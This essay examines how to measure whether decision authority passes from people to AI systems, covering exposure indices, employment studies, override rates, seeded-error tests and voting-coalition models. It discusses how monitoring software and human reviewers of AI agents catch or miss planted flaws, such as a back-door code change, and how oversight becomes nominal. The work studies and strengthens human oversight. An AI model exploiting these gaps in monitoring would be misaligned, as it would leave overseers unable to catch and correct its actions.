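The person who sets an AI agent's limits may be neither an engineer nor an executive. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that agents move power to whoever controls their objectives and permissions, rather than removing it from the organization. One of Shariff's examples is a treasurer who pays invoices but needs a department head's consent for anything above $500. Suppose the company gives this job to an agent and an IT administrator sets its limit at $5,000. The written policy still requires consent for a $3,000 invoice, but the agent pays it without asking. The administrator has taken over part of the department head's authority, perhaps without noticing.

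Shariff argues this but has not yet tested the proposed methods for measuring such gaps in a real organization. The argument is more convincing for permissions than for objectives. Software can enforce a spending limit exactly, so whoever sets the limit controls that part of the agent's behavior. An objective such as "keep our suppliers happy" leaves much more to the agent, and the result may surprise the person who wrote it. The administrator who wrote the objective also may not be the one with the power, if they only typed in what a manager had asked for.

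### Why the answer matters

If authority is concentrated in a small group, its members need to be accountable to the people their decisions affect. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that parliament should be able to check how an agency has translated a law into software, and that agencies should publish their decision trees so that citizens can challenge them. They also propose hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the software doesn't consider. Managers at Lynn understood the machines well enough but didn't want operators to program them, so better explanations alone would not have helped the machinists there.

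If nobody can explain or predict what a system does, holding someone responsible may do no more than assign blame. The company first has to regain some control, for example by using a simpler model, testing changes on a small scale or slowing the system down enough for people to intervene. These measures can cost money, so a company may not take them unless someone has to answer for the consequences. ATD needed to restore its automatic check and make a manager justify any decision to remove it again.

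## Why exposure indices and employment figures miss the transfer

A manager can test whether her own firm still has a working safety check, but a government has to rely on statistics to find out whether people across the economy are losing decisions to software. Those statistics are mostly exposure indices, which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and figures on jobs and pay.

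### How to build an exposure index

The usual recipe is to split each occupation into tasks, rate every task and average the ratings. The best-known example comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a piece of work takes without lowering its quality. They sorted the work into three categories:

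- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model alone would at least halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with tools:** the model alone would not, but software built on top of it could.

The main score counts directly exposed tasks fully and tool-dependent tasks by half. If an occupation has $n$ tasks, of which $n_1$ are in E1 and $n_2$ in E2, then

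$$\beta = \frac{n_1 + 0.5\,n_2}{n}$$

An occupation with one E1 task, two E2 tasks and one E0 task scores 0.5. If only direct exposure counted, it would score 0.25, and if tool-dependent tasks counted in full, 0.75. (In most of their results, Eloundou and colleagues also give an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones.)

They estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. They also stated that exposure doesn't distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers and policymakers use such scores, reports that people citing the numbers have not always included that warning.

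### What newer indices added

The 2023 ratings describe the models of early 2023, so the tasks need to be rated again. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues gave the original rubric to three newer models, the average exposure they produced differed 3.6-fold. Their ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work. Eloundou and colleagues' raters also tended to have trouble with tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgment, such as making decisions. The ratings are therefore least dependable for some of the work that is central to authority.

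Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven open models rate 18,796 tasks, with recent news and research to consult. They also weighted each task by its estimated share of working time:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i \pi_i \beta_i$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the share of time spent on task $i$, and $\beta_i$ is its rating. They found that adjusting their index to match real usage gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores if tool-dependent tasks get half weight, but more if only direct exposure counts. No data can settle which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much credit to give software that doesn't exist yet.

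Other research measures what people actually do with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", which counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. The measure gives automated use full weight and collaborative use half. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were theoretically exposed, but Claude covered only 33%. Anthropic has also adjusted exposure for how often Claude succeeds at a task.

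Shao and colleagues come closer to measuring decision authority. They asked 1,500 workers how much human involvement they wanted in each of 844 tasks. But a worker's wish to stay involved doesn't show whether the employer allows it.

### Two claims offices with the same score

Suppose a claims office employs 20 examiners, and their job consists of ten tasks. A language model could at least halve the time for eight of them: reading the form, finding the policy, checking dates, estimating damage from photographs, comparing past claims, deciding whether to pay, calculating the amount and writing the letter. It can't do much to speed up inspecting a damaged building or meeting an upset customer in person. The office's exposure score is

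$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 2 \times 0}{10} = 0.8$$

This office could have the software draft a recommendation and the examiner study the claim and decide, or it could have the software decide and the examiner sign. The score is 0.8 either way because the ten tasks are the same.

The score doesn't capture this difference because it is based on a list of activities, which doesn't record who has the right to decide. "Decide whether to pay" appears on the list whether the examiner makes the final decision or only signs it. A real example is the O\*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies", which the 2023 ratings treat as fully exposed. A language model could plausibly save half the time by preparing the paperwork for a doctor to approve, but the rating would be the same if it saved that time by approving refills itself.

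Weighting tasks by time doesn't help, because a veto takes very little time. An examiner who blocks three payments a day, at two minutes each, spends six minutes of a 480-minute day on vetoes, or 1.25% of her time. If the veto passed entirely to software and its exposure rating rose from 0 to 1, the office's score would rise by only 0.0125. If software instead took over two hours of previously unexposed letter writing, the score would rise by 0.25, though the examiner would lose hardly any authority.

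Observed exposure distinguishes automated from collaborative use, but it could still give a higher score to an office where people decide than to one where they don't. If the examiners used Claude for all eight exposed tasks and each task took the same time, the office would score 0.8 if that use was automated and 0.4 if it was collaborative. An examiner who makes the final decision may well ask for a complete draft with one instruction, which counts as automated use. Another who signs whatever she receives may go back and forth with the software over the wording of a letter, which counts as collaborative use.

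### What jobs, wages and labor's share would show

Employment figures would not separate the two versions either. Suppose the office pays its examiners $60,000 each and adds $3 million of value a year. Labor's share of that value is

$$\frac{20 \times \$60{,}000}{\$3{,}000{,}000} = 40\%$$

| | Software drafts, examiner decides | Software decides, examiner signs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
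| Examiners | 20 | 20 |
| Average pay | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Labor's share | 40% | 40% |
| Who settles a doubtful claim | The examiner | The software |

This example assumes equal pay, but wages might diverge over time. The company could pay examiners less for signing decisions than for making them. But if the law required a licensed examiner to sign and few people had a license, pay could stay high or even rise. Even a pay cut wouldn't prove that examiners had lost decision authority, because it could also result from new competition for the same jobs.

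Labor's share can even give the wrong impression of who decides. If the office where examiners decide claims dismissed 15 of them and still added $3 million of value, labor's share would drop to 10%, but the remaining five people would still decide every claim. The figure is more relevant for a whole country, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who earn less of the national income have less leverage over companies and governments. Even then, it measures one possible source of influence rather than the influence itself.

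### A study of unemployment in exposed occupations

Anthropic used observed exposure to look for early effects of AI on American jobs. Its March 2026 study compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose occupations had no observed exposure, using the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. The study's method, difference-in-differences, asks whether unemployment changed more in one group than in the other:

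$$\text{effect} = (U^{\text{exposed}}_{\text{after}} - U^{\text{exposed}}_{\text{before}}) - (U^{\text{unexposed}}_{\text{after}} - U^{\text{unexposed}}_{\text{before}})$$

If unemployment rose from 3.0% to 3.6% among exposed workers and from 5.0% to 5.4% among the others, the estimated effect would be 0.2 percentage points. Subtracting the second change from the first removes the influence of a recession that affects both groups equally, but it also removes any effect of AI that is the same in both groups.

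The unemployment gap between the groups had grown only slightly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study could detect an effect of about one percentage point, so it would probably have picked up a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed workers from 3% to 6%. In July, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory still saw no significant impact on the US labor market (Fortune, 2026).

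Young people may be the exception. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. Older workers saw no such drop. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to school.

Not every study finds small effects. Dominski and Lee, cited by Lund and colleagues, used a different index and found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in highly exposed occupations by early 2025. Anthropic also sells the technology it studies, though it published the unwelcome result about young workers along with the reassuring one.

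The March study is good evidence against a large wave of unemployment in the most exposed occupations up to that point, but it can't show whether the people who kept their jobs also kept their authority. A claims examiner who used to decide claims and now signs off on automated decisions is still employed as a claims examiner, so her answers to the survey's questions about her job and industry wouldn't change.

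Slower hiring of beginners could still affect control later if fewer people learn to judge claims for themselves. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The companies often got the most value from AI by reorganizing roles around it, which could shift authority without changing headcount.

One employment study does include figures that bear on control. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. To stay fully informed, even nontechnical staff would need to spend half their working week reading everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

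### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closest to being an exception among the large-scale measures. It covers how much people hand over to the model as well as which tasks they use it for.

Since early 2025 the Index has sorted conversations into automation and augmentation. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which a user assigns a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user mainly supplies corrections. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, works on a task with Claude or asks Claude to check their work. A few conversations fit neither category. The figures below are for Claude.ai, the chat service.

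| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

*Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) described the rise in directive conversations up to August as users entrusting Claude with more autonomy. By November, about half of that rise had reversed.

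Directive use is also a poor measure of autonomy. Anthropic recognized this in its next report, in January 2026, and introduced a separate rating, from 1 to 5, for how far users delegate decision-making to Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user gives one instruction and waits, but it involves little autonomy, because the paragraph largely determines the translation.

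The average autonomy rating in November 2025 was about 3.5. Software development and help with everyday life both scored close to that, so similar ratings can hide large differences in stakes. Claude assigns the ratings itself. Anthropic compared its classifiers with human judgment on small samples and considers them reliable about direction but not exact.

More automated use can coincide with less autonomy for the model. In November 2025, about three-quarters of the requests that businesses sent through Anthropic's API, which connects Claude to other software, were automated, compared with less than half of the conversations on Claude.ai. Yet Claude.ai users gave the model more autonomy on average. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found, Claude.ai users were collaborating with Claude slightly more often (augmentation) and leaving slightly more of the decisions to it (autonomy).

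In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that building a website leaves much more to Claude's judgment than translating a document does. Autonomy ratings also averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more of the same task in Claude Code. To produce a blog post, the median chat or Cowork user went through 13 rounds with Claude, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The difference was smaller but persisted when both groups used the same model.

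The autonomy rating rose between November and February, but the June figures compare products and don't extend that series. If people move work from chat to Claude Code, overall delegation will probably keep rising. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed June 26 as its last update.

### Delegating to a chatbot and losing authority at work

Someone who lets Claude choose the layout of her website can still reject the result, ask for another or do it herself, so a rising autonomy rating is not a direct measure of people losing control.

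People who delegate a lot to AI also seem to like doing so. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those with more automated sessions were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and autonomy at work. The respondents were regular users, and 53% worked in computing or management, so they may have more freedom than most workers to choose what they delegate. A claims examiner, for example, can't choose what to delegate when her employer installs the software and sets her quota.

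In an institution, the person who types the request may have no right to decide the matter, and the answer may bind somebody who never saw the conversation. Suppose an assistant at a company asks Claude to choose which of three offices the company should close. The conversation would probably get a high autonomy rating. The directors have kept their authority if they spend a week examining the choice and reject it, but they may have given it up if they approve it in two minutes. The transcript and its rating are the same in both cases.

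The ratings also give little information about the other three kinds of decision. Even if Claude had wide freedom within a conversation, the transcript may not show who set the company's goals, who wrote the rules in the request or who could reverse the result. API data are even narrower, because Anthropic's sample contains single requests and responses without the exchanges before or after them.

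Both versions of the claims office could send Claude the same request to recommend whether to pay a claim and explain why, and both could receive the same reply. The Index would then record identical exchanges that don't show whether the examiner studied the recommendation or just signed it.

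## Measures that show who decides

An insurer could count how often its examiners reject the software's recommendations instead of studying their messages to Claude. This measure, the override rate, is easy to collect because most systems already log it. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by a researcher at the policy institute RAND, lists it among the trends to watch. But the same override rate can occur with very different degrees of human control.

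### What the override rate leaves out

Suppose an examiner is informed about a claim with probability $E$, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, and the software is right with probability $a$. If she overrides the software only when she is informed and it is wrong, the override rate is

$$E\,(1-a)$$

and the share of all claims that go through with an error is $(1-E)(1-a)$.

| Office | $E$ | $a$ | Override rate | Errors that go through, per 10,000 claims |
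|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners check every claim | 1 | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| Examiners check one claim in ten | 0.1 | 90% | 1% | 900 |

Tracking the rate over time doesn't solve the problem. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the software may be making half as many errors, or the examiners may be checking half as many claims.

Overrides don't always correct errors either, as the managers who overruled their hiring test showed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also looking at the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spend, and reading individual cases.

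The override rate becomes more useful if the company also knows how often the software is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, suggests comparing the two rates. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. In the second office, dividing the 1% override rate by the 10% error rate gives an $E$ of 0.1.

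To find the error rate, someone has to re-decide a sample of claims from scratch, including claims that the examiners approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends auditing a sample of agreements to detect rubber-stamping. This takes more work when the software is accurate, because errors are rarer. If the software is wrong on one claim in a hundred, an auditor has to redo 1,000 claims to find about ten errors.

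### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded-error test avoids most of that work. The company plants known bad recommendations in the queue and counts how many the examiners reject. Because the software is wrong in every planted case, the override rate in those cases is $E$.

With 30 planted claims, the examiners who check everything would reject all 30, and the others would reject about three. Allowing for chance, the true rejection rate is probably at least 88% for an examiner who rejects all 30, and between 2% and 27% for one who rejects three. Thirty claims are therefore enough to tell these offices apart, but far too few to distinguish an examiner who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 80%.

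An examiner who rejected everything would also get a perfect score. The test therefore needs planted claims on which the software is right. Suppose an examiner who is uninformed about a claim rejects it with probability $g$. She then rejects a share $h$ of the bad recommendations and a share $f$ of the good ones:

$$h = E + (1-E)\,g, \qquad f = (1-E)\,g$$

Subtracting gives $E = h - f$. An examiner who rejects 90% of bad recommendations and 80% of good ones is informed only about a tenth of the time.

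Excessive rejection does occur, at least among AI reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgments by language models checking other AI systems' work. Showing the models an elaborate account of how the work was done did not make them miss more errors, but it led some of them to reject correct work. A test containing only errors would not have revealed this.

Anthropic has run a large test of this kind on people. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one permission request in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when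 the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It let through 6 that people had refused, and 110 got past both.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with real code at stake may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace permission requests with the automatic check for most subscribers.

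In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of permission requests. Many of these refusals must have causes other than danger, such as a user changing her mind. If people refused only dangerous commands and caught them at the testers' rate, 22% of all commands would have to be dangerous ($0.03/0.136 \approx 0.22$), which is hard to believe because most commands are probably routine. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, their $E$ would be nearer 11% than 13.6%.

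### Tests for AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues propose two seeded-error tests for frontier AI companies. In the first, testers would plant flaws, such as a code change that opens a back door, throughout the work of a company's AI agents. The company would report the share of flaws that got past both its monitoring software and its staff. In the second, testers would plant flawed proposals for decisions that only people may authorize, and the company would publish the share that people rejected.

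Other industries already test people's work using cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration adds false images of weapons to airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must analyze samples without being told the known results. Pistillo and colleagues know of no AI company that has published such a test of the people who review its monitoring software's alerts.

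The first test is valuable because it measures the whole chain. Suppose the software flags 90% of planted flaws, staff read half of the flagged cases, and they recognize 80% of the flaws they read. The company would then catch

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 36\%$$

of the flaws, although it could truthfully advertise monitoring software that detects 90%.

The second test is harder to run. A company may authorize only a few large training runs a year, and two planted proposals can only produce a score of 0%, 50% or 100%. Executives might also guess which proposal was fake. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so such tests probably overstate how much people catch in normal work.

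### When people catch an error but nobody stops it

A company can also pass a test of its oversight and still fail to act. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, recommends testing overseers with examples they ought to flag. One commenter replies that such tests focus on failures the testers expect and miss institutional reasons for not acting, such as fear of liability or slow responses to correctly identified problems.

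*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A planted error mainly tests access to information. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, adds that effective oversight depends on whether the institution is willing to accept the drawbacks of an override.

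A company could test some of this by tracking each planted claim through to the final decision. If examiners object to 80% of the bad recommendations but their managers uphold only a quarter of those objections, the office stops 20% of the bad recommendations. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends this kind of check, a retrospective analysis of whether reviewers could change outcomes. It calls arrangements that keep only the appearance of control "fictional human oversight".

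A test with planted claims takes up managers' time, and they must not know which claims are fake. Someone also has to cancel any payment before the money leaves. The test won't show how managers handle every kind of decision, because a planted claim for $2,000 frightens them less than a decision that could bring a lawsuit.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that a person be able to override a high-risk system, not merely be present.

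### Which groups can settle a decision

Seeded-error tests suit people who review many similar cases. They are less useful for a board or committee, where authority depends on how members' votes are combined. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to describe these bodies using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. It starts from decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome.

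A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose three people decide by majority vote whether to close an office. The company then changes the rule so that an AI system's recommendation stands unless all three object.

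| | Majority vote | Recommendation stands unless all three object |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal decisive coalitions | Any two people | The AI with any one person; all three people |
| Size | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Coalitions that include the AI | None | 3 of 4 |
| Chance that one person's vote changes the result | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last row comes from a standard calculation in voting theory, not from Moon and Boudreaux, and assumes that everyone else, including the AI, votes at random. The AI's own chance of changing the result would be 3/4. Two people who agree could once settle the matter, but now they can't if the AI disagrees. The smallest coalition still has two members, so tracking only that number would miss the change.

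The new rule is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power alongside people. They describe two other ways people lose influence. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options people see, as the software did for the hospital manager choosing a supplier.

Agenda control is the easiest form of control to miss. If software cuts twelve possible closures to two and the three people then vote by majority, any two of them can still decide between the remaining options, but even all three together cannot choose one of the other ten. An analyst would therefore detect this loss of control only by applying the metrics to all twelve.

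Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions when the stakes are high. Requiring only one person would achieve little, because the new rule in the example already has at least one person in every decisive coalition, and that person need only go along with the AI. Requiring that any two people be able to overrule the AI would protect the committee much better.

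In the model's end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This indicates concentrated power, but doesn't by itself show that machines hold it, because a company whose owner makes every decision alone fits the same description.

A bigger limitation is that voting rules show only formal authority. An analyst relying on them alone would identify the same coalitions in a diligent committee as in one that approves whatever the software suggests. Coalition metrics and seeded-error tests therefore work best together. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

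### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Approval rates can make it look as if people have lost control of an agent when they have only changed how they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. On this evidence alone, users seem to pay less attention as they gain experience.

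But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to intervene later, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Some of the difference may have other causes. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed beginners toward approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same data more cautiously, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase is about four interruptions per hundred turns.

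People also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had already received enough help. Like the override rate, the interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions people failed to stop. A tester could check this by planting a bad action in a session that doesn't require approvals and seeing whether the user interrupts.

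The later experiment with paid testers suggests that the approvals were a weak safeguard anyway. Someone who catches only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests loses little control by switching the requests off, though she may also gain little by interrupting the agent. Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, and recommends asking whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has an interest in this advice because it sells such an agent, but its data support the narrower point that approvals are a poor measure of attention.

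People seem to use their authority more when an agent asks them to approve something larger, such as a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how users and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each one as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

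This comes closer to measuring authority than any count of approvals, but it depends on a model's reading of the transcript. It also counts trivial and crucial decisions equally. If Claude makes 30% of the planning decisions, those could include the most important one.

Asking people how much they trust an AI isn't a good substitute for measuring who decides. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study in which 56 participants, mostly computer science students, judged AI answers about short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and said how they would handle a similar task in future. For the 64 answers that received the highest trust rating, participants said they would fully delegate a similar task in 27 cases and check the AI's output in 37.

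Because those were intentions rather than behavior, Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people hand over, what they check afterwards and when they take back control. Nobody has yet implemented or validated this method.

### Measures for the other kinds of decision

Overrides and approvals mostly concern single cases. The table adds measures that reach goals, rules and the power to stop or reverse a system.

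| Measure | Kind of decision | Data source | Cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Single cases | Software logs | Low | Keep files open longer, or publish only the average |
| Controls withdrawn from users | Rules, and overriding by customers | Settings and release notes | Low, even for outsiders | Weaken or hide a control without removing it |
| Time to stop or reverse | Overriding | Incident records and surprise drills | Moderate | Start the clock late |
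| Success without the system | Overriding | Periods of unaided work | High | Choose a quiet day and the most experienced staff |
| Who last changed the goal | Goals | Version histories and minutes | Low inside the company | Have a person sign a change that software proposed |

Average time per case can mislead even if nobody manipulates it. An examiner who spends 20 seconds on each of nine claims and 47 minutes on the tenth averages five minutes. A better measure is the share of claims that receive at least as much time as a competent examiner needs. Enough time is necessary but not sufficient, since an examiner can look at a file for five minutes without reading it.

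Outsiders can count withdrawn controls without the company's help, as trade journalists did when Meta removed placement exclusions. The count should include only instructions that the software must obey. Otherwise, a bid reduction of up to 90% would count as an exclusion. Changes to defaults should be recorded separately. When Anthropic made its automatic check the default in August 2026, nobody lost a control, because users could still switch back to approving commands themselves. But most people who never change their settings stopped approving commands themselves.

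Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes to stop an agent, from its action, through the software's warning and a person's review, to an effective response. That time can increase suddenly in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings and staff could review 50 a week, which is Anthropic's usual pace, reviewing them all would take almost two years.

The measurement also has to cover everyone whose cooperation is necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system in which the person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation, while overseers at other levels can stop the evaluation software. If only those overseers can prevent the next hundred errors, the measurement has to include the time it takes to reach them.

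People outside a company usually get its decisions reversed by appealing. A small number of appeals could mean that the company made few mistakes, or that people were afraid to appeal or didn't know how. A company could also keep the number low by hiding the appeal form. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking how accessible the procedure is, how often appeals succeed, and whether someone other than the original decision-maker re-examines the case.

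How well an organization performs without its automated system shows whether it can realistically switch the system off. Suppose a claims office decides 400 claims a day with software but only 100 without it. If its manager switches the software off for a five-day week, 1,500 claims pile up, so she will hesitate even if she suspects a fault. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise. Regular practice without the software would help preserve that expertise, but the office would decide fewer claims on practice days.

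Of these measures, a record of who last changed the goal costs a company the least, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to get. It should name both whoever proposed the change and whoever approved it. A test can then show whether the goal has any effect. If the directors tell the claims software to treat flood victims more generously and its recommendations stay the same, their authority to change the written goal doesn't give them control over what the software does.

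### A short set to publish

None of these measures counts how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that adoption figures don't show whether AI use is empowering or disempowering. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of their projects, or they may be doing projects they couldn't have managed before. The post suggests interviewing users to find out which.

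Comparisons of how much work people and machines do have the same weakness. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced text that would take one person at least 3,500 years to read. A person could have read almost none of it, but a computer verified the result. The volume of text does not show who chose the problem.

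The following set is small enough for a company to publish every year.

| Measure | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Share of planted bad recommendations that staff reject, minus the share of planted good ones | That few overrides mean inattention, or that many mean care |
| Share of staff objections that change the outcome in time | That an error someone noticed is an error someone stopped |
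| Minimal decisive coalitions, counted over all options | That a person with a vote has as much influence as before |
| Binding instructions that users can still give | That customers who keep buying have kept their control |
| Output and errors during work without the system | That people can afford to use an off-switch |
| Who proposed and approved the last change of goal, and whether behavior followed | That a signature proves a person chose the goal |

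Nobody has tested these measures as a set, and they would suit some organizations better than others. In an office of 20 examiners, planting three bad and three good claims per person each month would add 120 claims, which at ten minutes each would take 20 hours, less than 1% of the office's working time. The 60 bad claims would be enough to estimate the office's monthly catch rate to within about 13 percentage points. A committee that makes four decisions a year could never collect that much evidence, so it would have to rely on its voting rules, its records and an outsider's assessment of how it reached each decision.

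The company shouldn't choose the planted claims itself if it intends to publish the score, because it could pick errors that any examiner would notice, such as a claim for a house fire from someone who insured only a car. A regulator or an independent auditor could base the planted claims on mistakes that the software has made.
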